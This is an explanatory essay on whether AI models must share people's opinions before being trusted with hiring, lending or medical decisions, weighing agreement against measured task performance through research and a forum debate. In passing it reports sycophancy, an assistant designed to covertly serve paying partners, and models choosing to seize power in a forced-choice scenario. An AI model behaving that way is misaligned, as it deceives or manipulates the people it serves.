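# Must an AI model share our opinions before we trust it with consequential decisions?

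## The dispute and its terms

Large language models are computer programs that read and write text. Companies build them by training a neural network on very large collections of writing, then training it further to act as an assistant. An employer can use such a model to help choose which applicants to interview, a bank to help decide which loans to refuse, and a hospital to help judge which patients need attention first. These decisions are consequential, meaning that they seriously affect someone's life, liberty, health, money or safety. People disagree about what to check before giving a model a part in them. Some want its opinions and values to match those of the people the decisions affect, while others care only about how well it does the task.

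### The carpenter exchange

CivAI, a US nonprofit, put ethical, social and political questions to 20 leading models and published the answers in *AI Opinions*, an interactive page where visitors can compare them with their own. The page shows, for example, how each model would have voted in the 2024 US presidential election and whether it supports the death penalty. CivAI says these opinions matter because models already make decisions in hiring, finance and health care, people will give them more important ones, and many of these decisions depend on contested questions. To trust models with such decisions, it says, we want their opinions and beliefs to "closely and reliably match with our opinions and beliefs".

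In January 2026 jesenator, one of the people behind the page, posted it on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A commenter, concinds, quoted that sentence and replied, "No, I don't." For decisions about jobs and loans, concinds wrote, one has to run the models on the actual task and measure a large sample of their judgments against "well-defined objective criteria". Concinds called how a model would vote "supremely irrelevant" and compared asking about it to judging a carpenter's competence by whether he prefers cats or dogs.

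Two replies challenged the phrase "objective criteria". The user zuhsetaqi asked who defines them. Another user, godelski, wrote that if we had such criteria, the alignment issue would "effectively not exist". The alignment issue is roughly the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

The question from zuhsetaqi is probably the harder one to dismiss. A bank can score a model on whether borrowers repaid. Repayment is a standard of correctness, meaning an outcome or rule that lets anyone judge a decision right or wrong without relying on their own opinions. But someone at the bank chose that standard. If they had instead chosen the number of sound borrowers the bank wrongly turned away, a different model might have scored better. The claim from godelski seems too strong for narrow tasks, since a lender can score forecasts of default without having solved alignment.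 It is more convincing where a decision involves discretion, meaning the part that rules and facts leave open and the decider's values settle.

The carpenter comparison is also persuasive partly because it asks about pets, which have nothing to do with joinery. The carpenter's opinion on whether building codes are a waste of time would seem more relevant. A commenter called Herring argued along these lines, citing psychological research that links liberal politics in people with openness to experience. Herring wrote that openness may not matter in a carpenter, but one might want it in someone who runs a startup or works with people from various countries. An opinion could therefore be evidence of a trait that matters for the work, though Herring offered no evidence that the same correlation holds in language models.

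In the copy of the thread on the mirror site frontpage, jesenator concedes that jobs and loans better illustrate how machine-learning systems in general affect people than how language models do. Health advice, charitable giving or policymakers' use of AI for strategic decisions might be better examples, jesenator says, because they involve values and often lack well-defined objective criteria. This claim is narrower than the one on the page: jesenator more or less concedes to concinds the cases that can be scored against an agreed outcome, but still calls for shared opinions in the rest.

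### What a model's opinion is

A model's opinion is the answer it tends to give to a contested question when asked for its own view. The word implies nothing about consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends ascribing beliefs and desires to models, as long as we understand these in undemanding terms, and urges more caution about consciousness. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether an observer can infer a single hidden quantity, a degree of belief, from some of a model's outputs and use it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. They found this description useful for highly capable models, which is enough for the purposes of this dispute.

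"Tends" matters in the definition, because models answer with some randomness and react to wording. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, sample five answers to each of 50 questions on a topic such as immigration. A second model then assigns each answer a probability of supporting, opposing or staying neutral. The averages of these probabilities over all answers and questions make up the model's value on the topic:

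v(topic) = average of (P(support), P(neutral), P(oppose)).

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, control more strictly for wording. They used 72 versions of each of 239 policy statements, including paraphrases, a negation and a reversal, and sampled 30 answers to each version, for 2,160 answers per statement. They score each model from −1 to 1 on a policy. A score near either end means the model consistently supports or opposes the policy, and a score near 0 means its answers are inconsistent. By this standard, a single answer on a demo page is very weak evidence of an opinion.

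Opinions can also be about facts, values or policy. Bhatia and colleagues separate the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", which calls for a value judgment, from a request for the current immigration rate, which does not. Many contested questions are factual, such as whether the death penalty deters murder. Whether a state may ever execute anyone is a question of value, and whether a particular state should keep the death penalty is a question of policy, which usually depends on both facts and values. The kind of question affects how to interpret a disagreement between a person and a model. When a visitor to the CivAI page asked the models whether AI is a bubble, only two said yes. jesenator advised against reading much into this, since the models had no search tools and no information from after their training data ended. A person who disagrees with them may have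 newer information.

### Where the answers come from

A model's opinions start to form in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Ceron and colleagues sampled the training data of three open models and found about 1.7 to 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones in each dataset. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the stances of the models (r = 0.88), and most of the models showed this pattern before any later training. A correlation over eight issues cannot prove that the data caused the stances, but the data probably played some part.

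Later training, or post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Llama model on two popular datasets. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, the probability of neutrality hardly changed and the probability of support rose by 0.15. The next stage, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, rarely changed its stances much, because both answers in a pair tended to express the same values. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that post-training can also exaggerate a majority in the training data. If 70 per cent of the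 training examples carried one group's majority answer, the model typically gave that group's answer on more than 70 per cent of the covered questions. The effect was smaller when the model could reason before answering. All three studies used open models of 12 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of these effects in leading commercial models is an open question.

A model's answers also depend on the role it is assigned. In *The Persona Selection Model*, written at the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, beliefs and values belong more to the character than to the underlying network. They are unsure how complete the account is, but it explains why a model told to answer as a judge or a religious leader gives different answers.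 CivAI takes such differences as a sign that models lack stable values. That inference seems too quick, because an actor who voices other views on request has not changed his mind. The worrying case is a model whose answers shift when nobody has asked it to play a part.

The form of the question also matters. CivAI uses forced-choice questions, which require the model to pick one of the listed answers. jesenator told the thread that a hidden instruction tells the model to do this quite forcefully. The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* describes a question about a corrupt government that has crushed decades of peaceful protest. Most models chose to overthrow it and seize power themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to do nothing, but explained that its choice reflected the failure of the question's framework and was not an actual recommendation. Counting that answer as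 support for passivity would mistake an effect of the question's format for the model's opinion.

### Three things called trust

The word "trust" covers a feeling, a judgment and a permission, and arguments about AI slide between them easily.

Trust, as a feeling, is a person's confidence that a system will do what they rely on it to do. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) makes the standard distinction between this attitude, which belongs to the person who trusts, and trustworthiness, a property of the thing trusted. Both are specific to a task, so a person may trust a system to summarise a file but not to rule on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that measures of perceived trust can mislead, because users may misjudge how trustworthy a system is. Trust is worth having only when it is warranted, meaning that the system's actual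 qualities justify it. CivAI and concinds presumably both mean warranted trust when they argue about what it takes to trust a model.

Permission comes from institutions. A hospital that lets a model's decisions stand without review has granted it authority, however the staff feel about it. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) borrows the "delegated-autonomy boundary" from earlier work by Arora and colleagues. This boundary, set before deployment, specifies what may be delegated, under what graduated authority and with what oversight. Reliance means acting on a system's output, whether or not one trusts it, as a clerk with 300 files to process in one afternoon may have to do.

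*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a Google DeepMind report (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes two kinds of trust that bear on the dispute. Competence trust is users' trust that an assistant has the skills and capabilities to do what it is supposed to do. Alignment trust is users' trust that the assistant, its developers or both have the right motives and commitments towards them, so that the technology fits their preferences, interests and values. One of the report's examples shows that competence trust can be warranted when alignment trust is not. A user believes that an assistant books holidays to suit the user, but it is designed to favour hotels and airlines that have paid for privileged access. The assistant may make bookings flawlessly, so more tests of that skill would not uncover the problem unless someone thought to check whose interests the bookings serve.

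The proposal from concinds addresses competence trust, or task competence, which is how well a system performs the decision task when measured on cases of that task. CivAI's sentence is about alignment trust, but it adds a requirement of shared opinions. The DeepMind definition covers preferences, interests and values, and a decider can serve all of these without sharing a person's opinions, as a good doctor does for patients who vote differently. The person delegating has most reason to fear a preference gap, which is the difference between what the decider would choose and what that person would choose if both knew the facts. Shared opinions might be evidence that the gap is small, but they are not the same thing as a small gap.

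Some philosophers would reject talk of trusting AI altogether. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) draws on Annette Baier, for whom trust is reliance on another's good will, and on Russell Hardin, who requires that the other take my interests into account because they are mine. On this view, AI systems have no good will, so people can rely on them but not trust them. Gabriel and colleagues use the word more broadly, partly because people can trust a system in a derived sense, through the people who built and checked it. They also report the observation that the more evidence one has about how someone will act, the less one needs to trust them. If so, a thorough test of the kind concinds wants would make trust largely unnecessary for the task it covers.

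### What "match" leaves open

Agreement is closeness between a model's opinions and those of a named person or group, and CivAI's "our" names nobody. A loan decision involves the applicant, the bank and the public, who may well want different things. CivAI itself says that there is no consensus on what models should believe. Liu and colleagues' measure makes the difficulty exact. They keep only the questions on which the majorities of two groups give different answers, 200 of them for US political parties, and count the model's answers that match group 1 (n₁) and group 2 (n₂). The agreement score with group 1 is

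A = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

and the score with group 2 is 1 − A. On these questions every step towards one group is a step away from the other. A model at 0.5 favours neither, and it also contradicts each of them half the time that it sides with either. How close present models are to actual publics is a matter for measurement.

The dispute is also about which questions a model must agree with us on, since no human official agrees with us on everything. The Decoder's reporter asked the models ten times to name a favourite person from a list of four technology executives and Gandhi. Grok 4.1 Fast picked Elon Musk, who runs the company that made it, every time. This preference could matter a good deal in a decision that affects Musk's businesses, but hardly at all in reading a scan.

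A model and a person can also agree on a verdict but not on the reasons for it. Two judges might both refuse bail in the same case, one because of the evidence and the other because of the defendant's accent, and they may disagree in the next one. Survey scores such as the one above measure only agreement on verdicts.

Finally, a model that expresses our opinions may not act on them. Whether a model's stated opinions predict its decisions is an empirical question, made pressing by sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. A sycophantic model could agree with every user who questions it, and none of them would learn how it will decide a stranger's application.

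### The four positions

- The agreement view holds that a model should not make consequential decisions until its opinions are close enough to those of the people affected.
- The performance view holds that a model's opinions are beside the point and that measured competence on the task is what warrants trust.
- The conduct view holds that one should judge a model as one judges an official, by whether it keeps to the duties and limits of its role, whatever its opinions.
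- The view that human opinion is the wrong standard holds that people's opinions are often mistaken or unjust, so that a model which shared them would inherit the faults.

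## The case for requiring agreement first

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients it would suit. One has waited two years longer, and the other has three young children. Doctors can estimate how long each would live with the kidney, but no medical fact determines how to weigh the wait against the children. If the hospital's rules do not settle it, whoever decides has to rely on their own values. Supporters of the agreement view think that many consequential decisions are like this, so we should check a model's values before we let it make them.

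### The argument in premises

CivAI makes the argument in a few sentences. A fuller and stronger version runs as follows.

1. Consequential decisions contain discretion, because rules and facts do not settle every case.
2. The decider's values settle what rules and facts leave open.
3. No test covers all the cases that the decider will meet later.
4. A decider's values are evidence of how it will decide those cases.
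5. So anyone who is about to give a decider this power should check its values first.

One could try to remove the discretion by writing a complete rule, such as a points formula for kidneys. That would leave the decider with less to settle, but the people writing the formula would have to weigh waiting time against children themselves, and eventually there would be an unusual patient the formula didn't cover. The claim about discretion is weaker for narrow predictions such as loan defaults. A hospital could also tell the model which values to apply, so the model need not use its own. The limits of testing are less controversial, since any test uses a sample of cases.

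The case depends mostly on the claim that a model's values are evidence of its later decisions. A model's answer to a question about values is evidence that it would decide well only if models that would decide well give that answer more often than models that would decide badly. Suppose 80 per cent of the models that would weigh the children as the hospital wants say so when asked, and 40 per cent of the other models say the same. If the hospital began with even odds that a model would weigh the children as it wants, hearing this answer should raise the odds to two to one, or a probability of about 67 per cent.

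Even if all the premises are true, they show only that we should check a model's values. The agreement view also says that the model should not decide unless the check finds a close match. This requires the further premise that a mismatch would probably do more harm than the model's other strengths could make up for. That seems plausible if the model will be choosing between kidney patients and the mismatch is about how much a patient's dependants should count, but much less plausible if the mismatch is about a presidential election.

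A check before deployment may also go out of date. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, describes values as dynamic and concludes that alignment will need regular monitoring throughout a system's lifetime.

### Scale and supervision

The argument is stronger for a model than for a human official, partly because one model can decide millions of cases in the same way. Imagine 10,000 loan officers, some a little too harsh on self-employed applicants and others a little too lenient. If their leanings are independent and scattered around zero with a typical size of s, the average leaning of n officers has a typical size of

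s / √n.

If 10,000 loan officers lean independently, with no shared bias, their average leaning is typically about a hundredth the size of one officer's. If every bank uses the same model instead, its leaning does not average out, however many cases it decides. An applicant refused by one officer can try another bank, but the same model will probably refuse her again.

Real officers share a society and some of its prejudices, so their leanings cancel out less than this calculation suggests. A bank can also retrain one model faster than it can retrain 10,000 people. But it has to notice the problem first, which is a reason to look for it early.

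Supervision matters for a similar reason. If reviewers catch nine in ten of a model's bad decisions, one in ten gets through. If the hospital cuts back on review and they catch only one in ten, nine times as many get through, even though the model is no worse. A difference in values that did little harm while the model was advising a doctor could therefore do a lot once it decides alone. This seems to support requiring agreement before a model works unsupervised, but not before it is used at all.

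### Whether the reasoning should match too

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that many people prefer, especially when the stakes are high, to delegate to an AI that reasons as they would with enough time and information, and that can faithfully convey this reasoning. They call this cognitive alignment and want researchers to develop methods for achieving it. They argue that some people, organisations or governments may trust no other kind of AI to act for them on its own, but they do not claim that cognitive alignment is always best in high-stakes situations.

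Their evidence includes a survey of 150 people in the US, whom they recruited through the online service Prolific. They excluded eight for finishing unusually quickly or slowly. Participants read about three kinds of AI and assumed that all were equally accurate:

- Process-Hidden AI cannot accurately explain how it reached its output.
- Machine-Reasoning AI explains itself accurately, but its reasoning can feel foreign.
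- Human-Reasoning AI also explains itself accurately, and its designers intend its reasoning to mirror that of a thoughtful, informed person.

Although 86.6 per cent of participants could imagine a situation in which they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI, a statistically significant majority chose it for only five of the 16 specific uses in the survey. These included advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. Participants leaned towards Machine-Reasoning AI for fixing software, assessing investment risk and flagging card fraud, and towards Process-Hidden AI for scheduling meetings and predicting the weather. The survey had separate medical questions about ventilators and kidneys. If both are among the five, the list is complete and leaves out loans and job applications, which are CivAI's own examples.

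In a more detailed scenario, participants imagined running a hospital with more kidney patients than kidneys. When the hospital is short of staff, an AI chooses who gets a kidney, and some patients who miss out will probably die before another becomes available. Most participants considered accuracy essential, both here and in a similar scenario about a self-driving car. Over 25 per cent thought it essential that the AI decide much as they would if they had enough time and information, and another 25 per cent thought this very desirable. Participants also ranked six systems. They put Human-Reasoning AI that was easy to understand and modify first, a version that was easy to understand but impossible for them to modify second, and Machine-Reasoning AI that was easy to understand and modify third.

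This is reasonable evidence that people like the idea of an AI that reasons as they do, though it comes from a small American sample and hypothetical questions. It is weaker evidence for requiring agreement. In the ranking task, equal accuracy meant that every system matched the participant's own considered decisions equally well, so nobody had to choose between a system that agreed with them and one that decided better. Human-Reasoning AI was also described in flattering terms, as a thoughtful, informed adviser few people would object to. Many participants who explained their preference wanted to know how the AI had reached its answer, and Machine-Reasoning AI would also provide that explanation.

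Participants also rated, from 0 to 5, how much various qualities of an AI would affect their trust when stakes were low and when they were high. The rating for making the same decisions as the participant rose by 0.37 with higher stakes. The rating rose by 0.65 for accuracy, 0.76 for correcting biases the participant would be prone to, and 0.80 for clear explanations. Someone who wants an AI to correct their biases presumably does not want it to copy their judgment exactly.

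A better reason to care about reasoning is that agreement so far may not last, as with the two judges who refuse bail for different reasons. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, draw on earlier interviews about how people choose between kidney patients. Some considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, and some just counted how many features favoured each patient. Suppose a hospital tests a formula that adds points for each dependant, but only on pairs in which one patient has a single dependant and the other has none. The formula will give the same answers as the yes-or-no rule on those pairs, but it will later favour a patient with four dependants over a patient with one, while the rule treats the two alike.

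Cousins and colleagues therefore built models that simplify each feature with a learned rule, then combine the results into a choice. On kidney-allocation data, these models predicted people's choices about as well as other methods, or better. This suggests that a model can copy people's reasoning without becoming worse at predicting their choices, though the choices it predicts may still be bad ones.

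Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning a large language model writes out often differs from the computation behind its answer, so a user may be unable to verify that it reasons as she does. They also describe research on military medics, which suggests that people may need less agreement than the survey implies. Medics were willing to delegate to colleagues who would accept more or less personal risk than they would themselves, within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to someone who would put their own group's patients first. If people judge AI the same way, they may insist on agreement about a few such matters and tolerate differences on the rest.

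### A mathematical result about confidence

Another result concerns confidence in predictions rather than moral opinion, though it may seem to support the agreement view. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions with a model's help. A doctor, for example, forms her own confidence that a treatment will work, sees the model's confidence, and then decides whether to treat.

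Designers usually want a model's confidence to be calibrated, so that when it gives a group of patients a 40 per cent chance of responding to a treatment, 40 per cent of them do. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that a doctor using a calibrated model can still be unable to decide well. Their proof constructs an example from two probabilities, one low and one high, set here to 20 and 80 per cent for illustration. The example has six equally common kinds of patient, and the table gives the share of each kind for whom the treatment works.

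| Model's confidence | Doctor's confidence is low | Doctor's confidence is medium | Doctor's confidence is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | no patients | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | no patients | no patients | 80% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since the rows average 40, 50 and 80 per cent. The doctor's confidence is informative too, since the columns average 20, 50 and 60 per cent. Suppose treating someone in vain is exactly as bad as failing to treat someone who would have benefited. The doctor should then treat whenever the true chance is above 50 per cent, and if she could do this, she would be right 80 per cent of the time.

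But among the patients to whom the model gives 50 per cent, she would have to treat those about whom she has medium confidence and refuse those about whom she has high confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person does not decide this way, because if she treats at one pair of confidence values, she also treats when either value is higher. Under that rule, her best option is to treat all her high-confidence patients, plus the medium-confidence patients to whom the model gives 50 per cent. She is then right only 70 per cent of the time.

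The model's number is correct on average for all the patients who receive it, but wrong for those among them for whom the doctor has a particular level of confidence in the treatment. The doctor's confidence and the model's are aligned if the treatment works at least as often when either or both are higher. If they are perfectly aligned, at least one best policy follows the rational person's rule. Some policy that follows the rule still comes close to the best when alignment is imperfect, with a loss at most proportional to the misalignment.

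Multicalibration, a method from research on algorithmic fairness, can produce this alignment. It calibrates the model separately within chosen groups, which here are the patients for whom the doctor's confidence is low, medium or high. In the example, the model would give patients in the middle row 80 per cent if her confidence is medium and 20 per cent if it is high, instead of giving them all 50 per cent. She could then treat whenever the model's number was above 50 per cent and be right 80 per cent of the time. For this to work, the model must receive her confidence before it gives its own.

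The 2023 evidence on real people is suggestive at best. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people on four tasks. On a standard measure of how well predictions separate two outcomes, people with the model's help beat the model alone only at recognising cities, where alignment was best, scoring 84.7 per cent to the model's 84.4. Alignment was worst at guessing people's incomes from census data, where they scored 79.9 per cent to the model's 80.0. A comparison between such different tasks cannot show that alignment caused the better results.

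Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, then ran an experiment with 703 participants. Each saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card picked at random was red or black, and could revise the guess after seeing an AI's confidence. In three groups the AI was equally well calibrated, but the researchers varied how well its confidence aligned with participants' own by biasing which cards they saw. When their first guess was not the best one, participants in the better-aligned groups switched at least 15 percentage points more often. In a fourth group, the researchers used multicalibration to improve the worst-aligned AI, but the gain was only about 2 points. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds that even somewhat imperfect alignment can help people learn the best policy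 more efficiently.

A doctor and a model could have perfectly aligned confidence and still disagree about euthanasia. Their confidence values can be far apart, as long as the treatment works more often when either value is higher. The result also depends on an outcome that eventually shows whether a prediction was right. The choice between the two kidney patients has no such outcome, so the mathematics does not directly support matching a model's values to the hospital's.

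### Shared concepts

Before comparing a model's values with a person's, we also need to know whether the two understand the situation in the same way. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only through a building that she does not realise is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows about the route will conclude that she prefers fast food.

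The observer is doing what researchers call inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. The standard method assumes that the person plans with a correct picture of the world. Rane and colleagues instead infer her goals and her picture of the world together. They show that ignoring the difference can create a gap in performance of up to

γ · R / (1 − γ)² · d.

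Here d measures how much her picture differs from the real world, R is the largest reward at stake, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to later rewards. The limit is 2Rd at γ = 0.5 and 90Rd at γ = 0.9. A small misunderstanding can therefore matter a lot when someone plans far ahead, though the formula gives the largest possible gap, not the usual one.

In simulated mazes, the standard method inferred the wrong preferences with high confidence for walkers who did not know about shortcuts, while the joint method inferred the right ones. When 100 people watched the same routes, their inferences were much closer to those of the joint method. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can attempt to align their values.

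A survey can miss disagreements about what a principle means. A hospital and a model might both endorse giving a kidney to the patient in greatest need, yet choose different patients, because the hospital means the patient who will die soonest and the model's choices favour the patient who suffers most from dialysis.

But the example of Alice also counts against requiring agreement. An observer can understand that she believes the building is locked while knowing that it is open. If he shared her belief, he would be worse at helping her reach the bakery. Rane and colleagues give a good reason to require that a model understand the people it decides for, but it can understand them without agreeing with them.

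### Disagreement as evidence of poor judgment

Another argument for requiring agreement concerns who is likely to be right. If a model seems wrong about many moral questions, we might reasonably expect it to be wrong about the next one. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) gives a careful version of this argument, though it is about disagreement between people.

Elga defends the equal weight view, the view that you should give an epistemic peer's conclusions the same weight as your own. You count someone as a peer on a question if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. Suppose you and a peer watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won. If you could reasonably be 70 per cent confident that you were right, then after many such disagreements you could conclude that you were the better judge, without ever learning which horses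 had won. Elga thinks this is absurd, so he concludes that you should be 50 per cent confident.

The general rule also covers people whom you do not consider peers:

your confidence that you are right = your prior probability of being right, given the disagreement and its circumstances.

"Prior" here means setting aside how you and the other person reasoned about the disputed question. If a friend with a good record in arithmetic disagrees with you about a long multiplication, you can set that problem aside and still regard her as your equal.

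Moral disagreements often extend to many related questions. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions. She therefore does not count Beth as a peer about abortion, however clever and well informed Beth is.

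Someone who disagrees with a model about most questions of punishment could reason about it as Ann reasons about Beth, and decline to trust it with sentencing. This gives some support to the claim that a decision-maker's values are evidence of how it will decide. But the reasoning applies only to related questions. Beth could still be Ann's peer at multiplication, and a model's view of the death penalty is little evidence of whether it can find a tumour.

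The obvious reply is that this reasoning lets people dismiss anyone, however able, who disagrees with them about enough things. *Persistent disagreement*, a philosophical essay, makes a related objection to people who stick to their beliefs when a peer disagrees. If Jack can easily dismiss Jill's opinion, he has no reason to re-examine his own position or look for more evidence, so he loses a way of correcting his mistakes.

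Elga answers that people should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view often requires them to change their minds more than they usually do. He also accepts that Ann cannot judge Beth neutrally on the whole cluster of questions, so the equal weight view gives no definite answer there.

This seems a fair answer about what Ann should believe, but less fair when she is deciding which models to give power. If she rejects every model that disagrees with her, she may never see the decisions that would have shown her she was wrong. Beth can use the same reasoning to reject the models Ann likes, so a hospital that treats both women needs another way to choose a model.

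When later events show who was right, Ann can compare Beth's past decisions with her own. If Beth's record is better, Ann has a reason to trust her judgment on similar cases despite their other disagreements. Ann has no such record for the choice between the two kidney patients, and Beth's opinions about waiting times and children may be among the best evidence Ann has for deciding whether to trust her.

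## The case for judging performance on the task

A bank is in a better position than Ann because most borrowers eventually repay or default. It can give a model thousands of old applications and count the mistakes. Supporters of the performance view think a bank that can do this has little reason to ask the model how it would vote.

### Why a test is better evidence

In its strongest form, the argument for judging a model on the task is that its results there are strong evidence of how well it will decide, while its opinions on unrelated questions are weak evidence. Supporters can add that people who look for agreement tend to choose worse decision-makers.

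Suppose 52 per cent of the models that are good at judging loans would vote for a certain candidate, and so would 50 per cent of the bad ones. If the bank began with even odds that a model was good, learning its vote would raise the probability to only about 51 per cent. Now suppose that good models judge 90 per cent of applications correctly and bad ones 80 per cent. The bank tests the model on 200 old applications, and it gets 180 right. A good model is more likely than a bad one to produce this result by a factor of

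(0.9 / 0.8)¹⁸⁰ × (0.1 / 0.2)²⁰ ≈ 1,500.

Opinions about the task itself are better evidence than a vote. In the earlier kidney example, one answer doubled the odds that the model would decide as the hospital wanted. Eleven independent answers of that strength would provide as much evidence as the bank's test. But a model's answers to related questions are rarely independent, so the eleventh would probably add much less than the first.

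A test can also detect a model's values. If a model disapproves of self-employed people and this affects its lending, it will refuse too many self-employed applicants who would have repaid, and the bank can find the pattern in the results. If the disapproval never affects a decision, applicants have little reason to care about it. This argument seems right for the kinds of cases the bank has tested, but supporters of the agreement view worry mostly about the kinds it hasn't tested.

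### The epistemic spillovers experiment

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that looking for agreement leads people to choose badly. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) asked whether knowing people's politics makes it harder to judge their skill at an unrelated task, in this case sorting coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". Participants thought they could learn by trial and error what made a shape a blap, but there was no rule.

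In the first stage, 154 Americans recruited online sorted shapes and said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that a lower voting age would get young people interested in politics. After each answer, they saw how one of four sources had answered. They saw each source sort 20 shapes, and after each shape they also learned whether they and the source had been right. The sources were computer programs, though the participants thought they were earlier participants. Each program agreed with the participant on either 80 or 20 per cent of the political statements and was right about either 80 or 50 per cent of the shapes.

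Only the 97 participants who could reliably tell which sources were more similar to them continued. They rated each source's skill with shapes on a scale from 0 to 100, then sorted 120 new shapes. For each shape, they chose which of two sources to consult and could then change their answer. The researchers had told them they could earn a bonus for performing well. A second experiment, with small changes to the method, had 101 participants at this stage. The table gives its results after those of the first.

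| Source | Share of choices (%) | Rated skill |
|---|---|---|
| Similar politics, 80% right on shapes | 33, 33 | 75, 72 |
| Similar politics, 50% right on shapes | 30, 27 | 69, 67 |
| Different politics, 80% right on shapes | 24, 23 | 63, 62 |
| Different politics, 50% right on shapes | 13, 18 | 56, 58 |

Participants preferred accurate sources, but they also preferred politically similar ones. In the first experiment, they more often consulted a politically similar source who was guessing than an accurate source who disagreed with them about politics. The gap in the second experiment was in the same direction but smaller, and not statistically significant. In both experiments, participants rated the similar source who was guessing as significantly more skilled than the accurate source who disagreed with them about politics. They were also more likely to change their answers about a shape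 when the source who disagreed with their answer was politically similar.

The sources that participants chose were right about 67 per cent of the time on average. Choosing by coin toss would have given 65 per cent, and choosing an accurate source whenever one was available would have given 75. Politics was not the only reason participants did so poorly, since in the first experiment they had no clear preference between the two sources who shared their politics.

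The experiment has limits as evidence about AI. Participants thought the sources were people, and the researchers kept only participants who had noticed which sources were politically similar to them. The researchers also designed the experiment so that a source's politics didn't predict its skill with shapes. So the result is evidence against choosing a loan model by its political views, but much weaker evidence against asking a hospital's model how it would take a patient's children into account.

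Marks and colleagues also describe earlier work in which people judged financial assets while watching others do the same. When someone else judged correctly, participants gave that person considerable credit if they agreed with the judgment but hardly any if they disagreed. A manager who tests a model by checking whether its decisions look sensible might make the same mistake. Scoring the decisions against what later happened would avoid it.

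People also favour those who agree with them when the subject is political. In *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*, Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) asked 1,776 people how much they trusted a researcher who had written a book on abortion. The researcher had either a medical degree and long experience or a mechanical engineering degree and less experience. Participants trusted the engineer who shared their view more than the medical researcher who did not, with average ratings of 5.05 and 4.01. A shared view affected trust more than twice as much as expertise did. Abortion is partly a question of values, so some of this preference may be reasonable. But participants also thought that a researcher who agreed with them had spent longer studying the topic, which is harder to defend.

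### Formulas against experts

For more than 70 years, psychologists have compared expert judgment with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts of a case, for example by adding points for each previous conviction. In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl reviewed 20 comparisons and found that the statistical method was at least as accurate in all but one. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a much larger meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. Grove and Meehl summarise 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and conclude that the formula is "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the expert.

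There are exceptions. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that formulas for diagnosing disease were rarely better than doctors' judgment. Missing fewer diagnoses usually meant correctly clearing fewer healthy patients.

The formulas in these studies had no opinions, so a system does not need to share ours to predict well. But people chose what each formula should predict and which facts it should use, and it could not respond to anything else in the file. A language model can respond to an applicant's tone, name or hobbies. These studies are therefore a good reason to measure performance, but a weaker reason to expect language models to do well.

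### Bail and the missing outcomes

Some mistaken decisions are never discovered. If a judge releases a defendant who then misses court, the mistake is obvious, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have appeared. The Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, notes that this may push decision-makers towards harshness, and that refused loans have the same problem.

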